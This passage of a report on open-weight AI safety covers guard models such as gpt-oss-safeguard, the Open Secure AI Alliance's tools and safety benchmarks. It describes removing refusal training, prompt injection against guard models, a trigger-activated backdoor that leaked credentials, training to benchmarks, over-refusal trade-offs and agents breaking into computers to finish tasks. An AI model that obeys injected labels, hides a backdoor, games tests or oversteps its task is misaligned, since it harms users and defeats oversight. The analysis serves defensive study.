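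Price may matter as much as the delay. In AISI's long simulated attacks, one full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is weaker, but an attacker may accept that to get about seventy attempts for the price of one with Claude Opus.

### Safeguards that survive modification

Much of the case against release would weaken if developers could build safeguards that attackers cannot remove. Refusal training is a poor candidate because it teaches the model to withhold dangerous knowledge without removing that knowledge. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prevent the model from learning it. The simplest is to filter dangerous material out of the training data.

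OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had been trained on the full datasets. They trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests. gpt-oss did no worse on biology than o4-mini, which suggests that the cut had made little difference.

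That result is discouraging but narrow. Half of a large dataset may be plenty to learn from, and the comparison is rough because the two models differ in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, which reports that filtering does build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. The two teams filtered different material and tested it differently, so the gpt-oss result does not settle whether stricter filtering would work. The two studies also leave open how much harmless biology a model would lose through such filtering.

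Other approaches change the training itself. Amodei calls modular training strategies promising and mentions research on them by Anthropic and AE Studio. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites work on a "self-destructive" language model, part of research that aims to make models hard to adapt to harmful uses. Thinking Machines Lab is investigating whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, which it calls an open research question.

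Even a good filter on training data would help more against biological weapons than against hacking. Making a biological weapon takes specialised knowledge, which a developer can at least try to leave out, while hacking depends much more on general software skill. When gpt-oss failed its hacking challenges, it was mostly because it lacked persistence and skill with its tools, which are abilities that developers are trying to improve for ordinary customers.

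## Open safety tools and guard models

An attacker can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, but most people who build on one don't want to. A small company that runs a homework helper or a discussion forum usually wants the protections that come with a closed model. If it chooses open weights, it has to supply most of them itself.

### What a closed provider does for its customers

Customers of a closed model also get much of the developer's safety work. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm, and that it monitors its frontier models in most of the settings where people use them. This takes a lot of computing. Checking content against safety policies took up to 16% of the computing in some of OpenAI's 2025 launches, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

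A company that downloads weights gets whatever refusal training is in them, but nobody monitors its traffic or closes abusive accounts for it. Refusal training also follows the developer's idea of harm, which may not match the company's rules. For example, a video game forum might want to remove posts about cheating, which a general-purpose model has no reason to refuse to discuss.

A guard model fills part of this gap by classifying another system's inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed. The company can use it to check each message before it reaches the main model, each answer before the user sees it, or both. If the guard model flags something, the company's software can block it or pass it to a human moderator. Both models can run on the company's own hardware, so private conversations stay there.

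A guard model protects a service from its users, but the person running the service can remove it. Gene Moody of the security company Action1 said the same of safety controls in general in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Guard models therefore do little about the weapons and hacking risks that dominate the argument over releasing weights. They are much more useful for the everyday harms that a well-meaning company wants to keep off its service.

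### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model for text, as a research preview on 29 October 2025. It comes in two sizes, roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and OpenAI fine-tuned both from its gpt-oss models. The licence lets anyone use, change and deploy them.

Suppose the video game forum wants to use it. The staff first write a policy that defines cheating and explains how to handle borderline posts. For each new post, the forum's software sends the model the policy and the post. The model then generates a chain of thought, which is written reasoning about how the policy applies, followed by a label. The forum decides what to do with flagged posts. The staff can read the reasoning, and if they disagree with the label, they can reword the policy and try again. They can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, depending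 on how long they are willing to wait.

A traditional classifier in effect infers the rule from thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe, without being given the policy itself. It runs quickly and takes little compute, but collecting the examples is expensive, and someone has to retrain it if the rule changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum can change a rule by editing a document, but the model has to reason about every post, which takes more time and compute. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or fast-changing harms, for subtle ones, and for platforms that have too few examples to train a classifier.

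OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It gave that model policies and content to label, and rewarded it for matching the judgments of human experts. ROOST, the non-profit that helped prepare the release, describes gpt-oss-safeguard in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* as a model "currently used" in important products. OpenAI describes it more modestly, as an open-weight implementation of the approach behind Safety Reasoner. Outsiders can study the method without having the tool OpenAI runs.

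ROOST's further claim that the model can explain why it made a decision is too generous. OpenAI warns in its technical report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. The reasoning is still useful for finding out why a policy isn't working, but a moderator who copied it into a ban notice might be citing a rule that isn't in the policy.

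### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested the two models against Safety Reasoner, the original gpt-oss models and GPT-5 in its thinking mode.

| Model | Every policy right at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
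| GPT-5 thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first test is strict because the model gets several policies at once and scores only if it labels the text correctly under all of them. A model that labeled text correctly under each of five policies 86% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy from the 46.3% score.

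The other two columns use public datasets. ToxicChat consists of real questions that people asked a chatbot. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flags that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of violations that the model catches. It equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high.

The extra training helped most on the strict test, where the larger model scored almost 14 points higher than gpt-oss-120b, compared with about 2.5 points higher on the public datasets. The smaller model did nearly as well as the larger one throughout, and slightly better on ToxicChat. This helps companies with limited hardware.

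OpenAI ran all three tests itself, and on both public datasets it used policies adapted from its own. The main attraction of gpt-oss-safeguard is that other organisations can write the policy, but none of the tests separately measures how well the model handles a policy written outside OpenAI. ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, said the model was "skillful at understanding different policies" in ROOST's testing, but OpenAI's announcement includes no figures from that testing.

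The multilingual results are even less useful to a platform for judging moderation. OpenAI gave the models a general-knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages. At high reasoning effort, the larger model averaged 80.9%, close to gpt-oss-120b's 81.3%. It scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba, while the smaller model scored 52.6% in Yoruba. OpenAI says the exam tests the models as chatbots and doesn't directly assess classification. The low Yoruba scores are a reason for a Nigerian platform to be careful, but they don't measure how many Yoruba threats the models would miss.

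Another chatbot test may matter more than OpenAI suggests. Each model was instructed not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, then given a user message designed to make it say so. The larger guard model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, each worse than the gpt-oss model it came from. OpenAI considers this less important because guard models aren't meant to converse with users, but they do read what users write, and someone could add a line to a post telling the model to label it as allowed. The technical report includes no test of that kind of attack on classification.

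OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. It also says the model can be too slow and expensive to run on everything people post to a large platform.

Other open-weight guard models include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. Nvidia offers NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for enforcing safety policies around a model. In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, which classifies more than text, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. OpenAI's technical report doesn't compare gpt-oss-safeguard with any of these, so a company can't rely on it to choose between them.

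A company would learn more by testing candidate guard models on its own messages, labelled by its own staff. It would have to search for violations deliberately, because if 0.5% of messages break the rules, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about five.

### A fast filter first

Reasoning takes time and compute, so OpenAI uses it selectively. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first flag content on those subjects, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. In some cases it does this in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait and OpenAI can still step in afterwards.

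In a hypothetical example of this arrangement, a platform receives 1,000,000 messages, 0.5% of which break its policy. A fast filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless messages. A guard model then checks the flagged messages, catching 90% of the violations among them and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Violations | Harmless messages | Flags that are right |
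|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 5,000 | 995,000 | – |
| Flagged by the filter | 4,750 | 49,750 | 8.7% |
| Flagged again by the guard model | 4,275 | about 498 | about 90% |

The two stages together catch 85.5% of violations. The guard model checks only 54,500 messages, about one in 18. If it checked all 1,000,000, it would catch 4,500 violations but wrongly flag 9,950 harmless messages, so only 31% of its flags would be correct. The filter therefore saves money and makes the final flags much more reliable, but 250 violations never reach the guard model.

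The calculation probably overstates the guard model's accuracy. It assumes that the model wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages the filter passes on, but those are likely to be the confusing ones, such as a news report about a bombing. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of them, only 63% of the final flags would be right.

The reliability of flags also depends on how rare the harm is. With the original error rates but violations in only 0.05% of messages, about 46% of the final flags would be correct. A platform therefore can't expect a guard model that works well for insults to be as reliable for a harm that is ten times rarer.

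### Error rates for child safety

A platform needs to know the error rates of its tools to make this calculation, but in some fields developers rarely publish them. For example, platforms use classifiers to find previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers" for this. In November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier with a detailed account of its performance, based partly on data from past cases held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

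The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported, a gap that a single average would not have shown. If real cases resemble the test set, the classifier would miss about 39 in every 100 images of abused Black children and 10 to 16 in every 100 for the other groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They also note that nobody can say whether rival classifiers are better, because their developers don't publish comparable figures. One co-author, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which works closely with OpenAI, so the praise is not fully independent. The argument still holds because a platform that knows about the gap can lower its threshold for flagging images or send more of them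 to human reviewers.

Rodriguez and colleagues note that researchers have found similar disparities in text moderation. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard includes a test of social bias in answering questions, and both models did better on it than the originals. The report doesn't break down classification errors by group or dialect, so a forum would have to run its own tests to find out whether the models flag some of its users unfairly.

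### ROOST and the teen-safety policies

ROOST's role in gpt-oss-safeguard was largely to connect OpenAI with the model's potential users. Over several months, it helped identify what developers needed, tested the model and produced documentation. On release day, it launched the ROOST Model Community, where researchers and safety teams can share test results and advice on using open models for moderation. It also planned a hackathon with OpenAI and Hugging Face in San Francisco that December.

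ROOST values the fact that nobody can withdraw gpt-oss-safeguard. Such permanence is the main objection to releasing a general-purpose model, but a small platform that builds its moderation around a guard model has good reason to want it, because the platform could keep running its copy even if OpenAI stopped developing the model.

A guard model is only as good as the policy it gets, and OpenAI says even experienced teams struggle to turn a broad safety goal into precise rules. Some of the help available is training in how to write them. OpenAI has also published ready-made policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set on 24 March 2026 for services that teenagers use. They cover six areas:

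- graphic violent content
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

Developers can paste the policies into gpt-oss-safeguard or another reasoning model, then adapt or translate them. Two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, advised on what the policies should cover and on difficult cases. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said many developers had been starting from scratch and that the policies help set "a meaningful safety floor".

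OpenAI calls the set a starting point and says it doesn't reflect the full extent of its internal policies. This first release has no separate area for suicide and self-harm. That gap is noticeable because OpenAI faces lawsuits over suicides in which its chatbot allegedly played a part, as Techzine's *OpenAI launches tools to help develop safer apps* reports.

The six policies also deal mainly with the content of messages, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot for five hours a night may never see a message that breaks any of them. Everyone.ai has written a first policy of its own on how a model behaves towards young people, including whether it encourages them to rely on it too much. Such behaviour is probably harder than content to judge one message at a time.

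### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Guard models mostly check what people and models write. More and more companies use AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line and can do damage without writing anything offensive. Nvidia and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to share open tools for securing agents and other software.

In the alliance's founding post, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia cited Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 as proof that defenders need models they can run themselves. It argued that an agent's safety depends on the whole system around the model: the permissions, the logs, and the "harness", which is the software that gives a model its context and tools. Nvidia also asked policymakers not to impose blanket restrictions on open models, so the alliance has been partly a lobbying effort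 from the start.

Counts of the Open Secure AI Alliance's founding members range from 27 in Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders’ hands* to 35 in StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches with 35 Members* and "nearly 40" in Infosecurity Magazine. The list in Nvidia's post later grew, and by late October it had 122 names, including Nvidia's. Nvidia calls all of them "inaugural partners", although Amazon joined on 4 August. GitLab, which announced its membership on 19 October, was not yet on the list.

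Microsoft, Mistral, SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines Lab are members. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were not members at launch or in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Asked about OpenAI, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said that several big companies had not signed and that hundreds more were waiting for approval, but he did not explain why OpenAI was missing.

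Three of the four do share security work elsewhere. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced Akrites, which finds and repairs flaws in critical open-source software. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among its founding members, who promised engineers and money. The Open Secure AI Alliance says it builds on Akrites. The three companies also took part in the launch of an older group, the Coalition for Secure AI (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium*, 2024). Their absence from Nvidia's alliance is therefore weak evidence about their willingness to cooperate on security. They may just dislike its position on open models, or Nvidia's leading role.

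### What the members contributed

Members have contributed a wide range of tools:

| Contributor | Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenShell | Limits what an agent can see and do |
| Nvidia | Garak | Scans language models for data leaks and jailbreaks |
| Microsoft | PyRIT | Automates red-teaming |
| Microsoft | RAMPART | Turns past incidents and red-team findings into repeatable tests |
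| Amazon | Cedar | Sets enforceable rules on what an agent is permitted to do |
| Capital One | VulnHunter | Checks the security of code |
| Cisco | Antares | Small models that locate known vulnerabilities in code |
| Uber | ADR (parts of it) | Reconstructs what an agent did, from prompt to outcome |

These tools do different jobs. Garak and PyRIT can find weaknesses before a company releases a system. OpenShell and Cedar restrict an agent while it works, which can limit the damage even if someone tricks the model. ADR helps investigators afterwards. A small company would still have to choose between the tools and fit them together, which takes expertise it may not have.

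Some of the contributions Nvidia lists are not finished open tools. As of the August update, Okta was still developing its examples of how to manage agents' identities, and CrowdStrike was adapting an Nvidia model and reporting results from its own internal tests. SpaceXAI had published its coding agent but was still planning to release the weights of its Grok models.

Some of the work would also have happened without the alliance. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) describes membership as an extension of work the company already did in public. The alliance may help people find such work or make the tools work together better, but it can't take credit for creating them.

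A shared reporting system would be a clearer product of the alliance. On 4 August the Linux Foundation published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written by a working group of members. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would then warn those affected, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and publish advice based on the evidence. No company could do this with only its own incidents. It will be difficult because companies have to trust the exchange with their most embarrassing failures. In early September the alliance was still asking for comments on the draft.

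The alliance's partners also helped Nvidia and Microsoft build Model Risk Bench, a set of tests for model safety that Nvidia released in December.

### The move to the Linux Foundation and the sceptics

Nvidia handed the Open Secure AI Alliance over to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after its launch. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that one company had largely directed an industry group, and wondered why Nvidia had not chosen a neutral host at the start. He expects the change to make it easier for other companies to contribute code and research. That seems right, because competitors now have less reason to fear that Nvidia will steer the work towards its own products. The Linux Foundation is still not a neutral judge of open models, because it was one of the alliance's first partners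 and has supported such models from the beginning.

Other objections came from Kevin Kirkwood, the head of security at Exabeam, who told Infosecurity Magazine that the major frontier developers need to take part and that the industry needs rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. Shared tools can't settle liability, but good logs from a tool like ADR would help to establish what an agent did.

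John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, said many new AI security initiatives are trying to set standards before governments regulate. Weatherford more or less confirmed this for Nvidia when he told a conference in Prague that the company was "trying to get in front of this conversation" about new laws. The tools may still be good, but governments should be careful about treating the alliance's existence as a reason not to legislate.

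Open contribution can let in malicious code. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC told IT Brew, in *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*, that this has often happened in open-source projects. A security tool would be an attractive target because its users give it access to sensitive systems. Dickson expects more projects to sign their code cryptographically, which lets users check that it hasn't changed since it was signed, but not whether it was safe in the first place.

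### Evidence of use

At the Prague conference, a questioner suggested that the alliance might be a symbolic gesture and that its members might not want to share with rivals. Weatherford said its success would depend on the participants and pointed to how many there were. But joining requires little, so many members could join and still share very little.

Uber provides the best figures on use. Its full ADR system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. Like OpenAI's moderation, it combines a quick first check with a slower investigation of likely threats. Uber built the system for itself and has published key components of it. The figures, which are Uber's own, suggest that the design works at a large scale, but they don't show that anyone else has adopted it.

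There is less public evidence about the use of gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI named SafetyKit, Tomoro and Discord as early testers alongside ROOST, but testing the model doesn't show that they rely on it. The CybersecTools directory entry *Tinfoil GPT-OSS Safeguard 120B* lists a version of the larger model from a company called Tinfoil, so at least one business apparently expects to find customers for it. Download counts would add little evidence, because developers can download a model, try it briefly and never use it again.

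Platforms could provide better evidence by reporting how many messages they screen with the model, how often moderators overturn its labels, and what they used before. The previous tool matters because a platform gains more by replacing a word filter than by replacing a good classifier. The ROOST Model Community would be a sensible place to publish this information, since ROOST set it up partly for members to share test results.

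## Shared safety benchmarks

A small company that has found a guard model still has to choose a main model. Developers publish safety scores for their models, but they often pick the tests themselves, so one developer's scores are hard to compare with another's. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues noted in *HELM Safety* (2024) that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of leading models used only 12 of them as of March 2024. Their project, at Stanford University, ran five benchmarks on 24 models in the same way.

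A benchmark reduces harm only if someone acts on its results, such as a developer who fixes a weakness or a customer who chooses a safer model. Microsoft tried to encourage customers to do this in June 2025 by adding safety rankings to the catalogue where its cloud customers choose models. The catalogue also has a chart that plots each model's safety against its quality (Liu, 2025, *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*).

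### How a benchmark produces a score

The makers of a safety benchmark list the hazards they want to cover and write test prompts for each one. They send the prompts to a model, and a judge, usually another AI model, decides whether each response is acceptable. A formula turns the judgments into a score, which is published next to the scores of other models.

FORTRESS (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a shared safety benchmark included in Inkling's model card, covers three domains: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. Experts wrote 1,010 prompts designed to get harmful help from a model. Each prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response, which a panel of language models answers, according to Scale AI's *Fortress*. For a prompt about fraud, one question might be whether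 the response includes a usable script for deceiving a bank. Such specific questions leave the judges less room for interpretation than a general instruction to look for harm.

Sharing helps at each of these steps. With a common list of hazards, developers mean the same thing when they report a failure on "violent crime". Shared prompts save money, since a start-up can't easily hire experts to write a thousand questions about weapons and terrorism. If everyone also uses the same judge and formula, a difference between two scores is more likely to come from the models.

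For safety scores to be comparable, developers need to share a benchmark's attack methods and judge as well as its prompts. HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, originally wrapped each request in one of 16 attack methods and judged the responses with its own classifier. Stanford's HELM project sends the requests directly and uses a different judge, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. Both produce a "HarmBench" score, but a model that refuses a plain request may answer the same request when it is wrapped in an attack. A customer who compares one developer's score from the original with another's from HELM could easily choose the less safe model.

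Publishing the prompts also makes it easier for a model to pass a benchmark without becoming safer. Developers collect much of their training data from the web, where copies of the prompts may appear, sometimes with discussion of the right answers. A developer can also train on the prompts deliberately, which can be honest, since benchmarks are partly meant to help developers fix weaknesses. But the model may learn to refuse those particular prompts without getting better at recognising similar requests.

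Even without such training, a fixed test becomes less useful as models improve. The Stanford lab marks HarmBench as saturated, which generally means that the better models score too close to the limit to be told apart. If every developer relies on the same list of hazards, they will also all tend to neglect any hazards missing from it.

### Refusing too much

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, but it would be useless. Benchmarks therefore need to measure over-refusal, where a model turns down a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. A common example is a programmer asking how to "kill" a computer process. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a test of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests of this kind with unsafe ones, although this test too is now saturated.

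A single score has to combine the two kinds of error, and the way it does so can change which model wins. Consider two hypothetical models:

| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 94% |
| Legitimate requests answered | 70% | 97% |
| Equal weight to both | 84.0 | 95.5 |
| Refusals count twice as much | 88.7 | 95.0 |
| Refusals count nine times as much | 95.2 | 94.3 |

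Model A is better at refusing harmful requests, but it also refuses 30% of legitimate ones, so B scores much higher when the two measures are weighted equally. If refusing harmful requests has weight *w* and answering legitimate ones has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 70 + 28*w* and B scores 97 − 3*w*. A overtakes B only when *w* is above about 0.87. Whether such a high weight is reasonable depends on the harm. A service might accept many needless refusals to prevent one answer that helps with a biological weapon, but far fewer to prevent one rude joke.

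A's lead on harmful requests may be due to chance. If each model received 100 harmful prompts, A answered two and B answered six. Assuming the two sets of responses are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.98 × 0.02/100 + 0.94 × 0.06/100), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval for A's advantage runs from about −1.4 to 9.4 points, which includes zero. With 500 prompts each and the same percentages, the interval would be 1.6 to 6.4 points, and the lead would be much more convincing. The 27-point gap on legitimate requests is far too large to be due to chance, even with 100 prompts.

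FORTRESS pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one, and its 2025 results include an example of this problem. Both of its scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The last column, which Scale AI does not calculate, subtracts each score from 100 and takes the unweighted average.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score | Average, higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 82.1 |
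| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 60.9 |

Scale AI ranks models by the risk score alone and gives over-refusal in brackets, which puts Claude ahead of o1. A plain average of the two scores puts o1 ahead, and Claude leads only if the risk score has more than about 69% of the weight. The right weighting depends on how bad a missed attack and a frustrated user would each be for the customer, so a better formula can't settle it. Publishing both scores, as Scale AI does, lets each customer decide.

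### Model Risk Bench and the taxonomy behind it

Microsoft and Nvidia have tried to agree on the first step, the list of hazards. In October 2026 they published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models on their own hardware. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the guidance sorts 30 types of risk under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

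A bank and a game forum could run the same open-weight model and face different dangers. Michael Scovetta of Microsoft says a company needs to understand what it is using the model for and what could go wrong in that use. A taxonomy helps mainly as a checklist. The bank can use it to remember to consider whether its model might disclose customers' data, but still has to decide how much that matters.

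Microsoft and Nvidia also tell companies to check where a model came from before they test how it behaves, because someone may have altered the file and passed it on. They write that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is", and they recommend a cryptographic signature.

Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When they ran the model in a coding tool and the trigger appeared, it disclosed the project's credentials. A benchmark could give such a model an excellent score if its prompts didn't include the trigger. A signature would expose tampering after release, but not a backdoor planted by the original developer.

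On 1 December 2026 Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, which combines the risk definitions with tests and methods of further training. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that developers can download it from the code-sharing site GitHub. Nvidia built it with Microsoft and several partners of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Scale AI, Cisco and Hugging Face. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

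A company would use it in a loop, testing a model, training it further to correct the weaknesses, then testing it again to see whether the training worked. In *助力 AI 管控*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes some of the partners' contributions. Cisco contributed models and tools for securing code, detecting risky tool calls, protecting personal information and tracing a model's origin. Goodfire is working with Nvidia on a monitor that looks for harmful intent in a model's internal activity. This could allow more precise intervention than a refusal, which is useful when the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user is planning.

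Putting the test and the training in one kit is convenient, especially for a small developer, but it also makes training to the test very easy. If a company trains a model on prompts much like those it will use to retest the model, the score will rise whether or not the model has learned anything general. The company should reserve some hazards or styles of attack for the final test. It should also rerun the harmless prompts, since the easiest way to improve a refusal rate is to make the model refuse more of everything.

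*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, and proposed four approaches to evaluation suited to the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Model Risk Bench, a free kit, could make a real difference if developers lacked tools or money, but it will probably change much less if they skipped the tests because no customer or government asked for them.

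### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The taxonomy got its first large public use the day Model Risk Bench was released, when Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index based on it, covering 56 models. The index combines a company's willingness to be compared with results buyers can read at a glance, which neither a taxonomy nor test code provides.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index draws on five evaluations. Four are adapted from the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to test whether models still refuse when a user applies common attack techniques. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. Refusals count for more because the index covers especially serious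 harms.

Artificial Analysis lists 15 examples of risks under the taxonomy's five headings, and the first version of the index tests four of them: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Future versions are meant to cover the other 11, which include deception, the disclosure of personal data and malicious tool calls, where an agent misuses the software it controls.

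Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias and manipulation because people disagree about the correct response. It wanted to begin with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This is a sensible place to start, since a ranking that depends on contested political judgments would persuade few people. But a high score is weak evidence that a chatbot won't flatter lonely users or that an agent won't delete the wrong files.

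Hacking also fits the description less well than child abuse does. Hugging Face's investigators had a legitimate reason to show a model real attack commands, and commercial models refused to read them. The harmless half of the index can detect such over-refusal only if its prompts include material as alarming as a real attack log.

Differences in test conditions also complicate comparisons between open and closed models. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, where filters may block a request before the model answers. It runs open models on local hardware without a separate safety classifier. The aim is to simulate what a motivated attacker would encounter.

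A skilled attacker could train away an open model's refusals, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, so the model's score probably overstates how well it would resist such an attacker. The same score probably understates the safety of a homework service that adds a good guard model to it. The index is most informative about people who download a model and use it without changing it or adding safeguards.

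Artificial Analysis says recent incidents have shown models pursuing their goals persistently, with harmful side effects, which is a good reason to want better tests. A refusal rate doesn't measure this, because an agent can break into a computer to finish a task without being asked to. To detect this behaviour, a tester has to give the agent a task and tools and watch what it does.

Twenty-six industry partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, helped choose which harms to prioritize. Several of them train models themselves, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not partners. Partners with models in the ranking have an interest in which hazards count, so the results for each evaluation are worth checking as well as the total.

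### AILuminate

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and researchers, developed AILuminate, a safety benchmark that grades AI systems. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark. MLCommons published the first results from that version in December 2024.

Its 12 hazard categories are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health or law. It is broader than the Safety Index and includes areas where the right answer depends much more on judgment.

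MLCommons prepared about 24,000 prompts and kept half of them hidden for the official test. Developers can practice on the other half to look for weaknesses in their models. AI evaluators mark each response as acceptable or as a violation of MLCommons' written standard.

Most grades compare a system's violations with those of a reference that MLCommons built from the results of small, easily obtained open-weight models.

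| Grade | Share of responses that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's share |

A relative grade is easy to understand and gives developers a realistic target, but it can mislead because the same grade can reflect different violation rates. If the reference violates the standard in 2% of its responses, a system with a 3% violation rate would just about earn "Good". If the reference violates it in 8%, a system could earn the same grade with 12%. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that good grades indicate a low risk relative to the reference, within the hazards that the benchmark covers.

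No system received "Excellent" in the first results. The only one graded "Poor" was OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo was among the most open models available by the strict definition, since the institute publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, but this openness did not make its default answers safe.

"Excellent" is the only grade that doesn't depend on the reference, and it is very hard to measure. Suppose a system violates the standard in 0.1% of its responses, but the AI judge wrongly marks 1% of acceptable responses as violations and misses 10% of real ones. The measured rate would be 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1.1%, which is about eleven times the true rate. The judge's false-positive rate has to be well below the violation rate being measured, or people have to check the responses it flags.

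MLCommons acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" from such errors, from the choice of prompts, and from variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. It adds that the prompts are artificial and that the benchmark doesn't test longer conversations. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model*, written for a 2024 trial version, says that a good result means only that the testers found no critical weakness.

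The AILuminate grade is based on violations and does not reflect over-refusal. A system that refused all 12,000 hidden prompts would earn "Excellent", even if it also refused harmless requests. A company choosing a chatbot would do well to consider the grade alongside results from a test that includes harmless requests, such as FORTRESS.

### Testing in other languages

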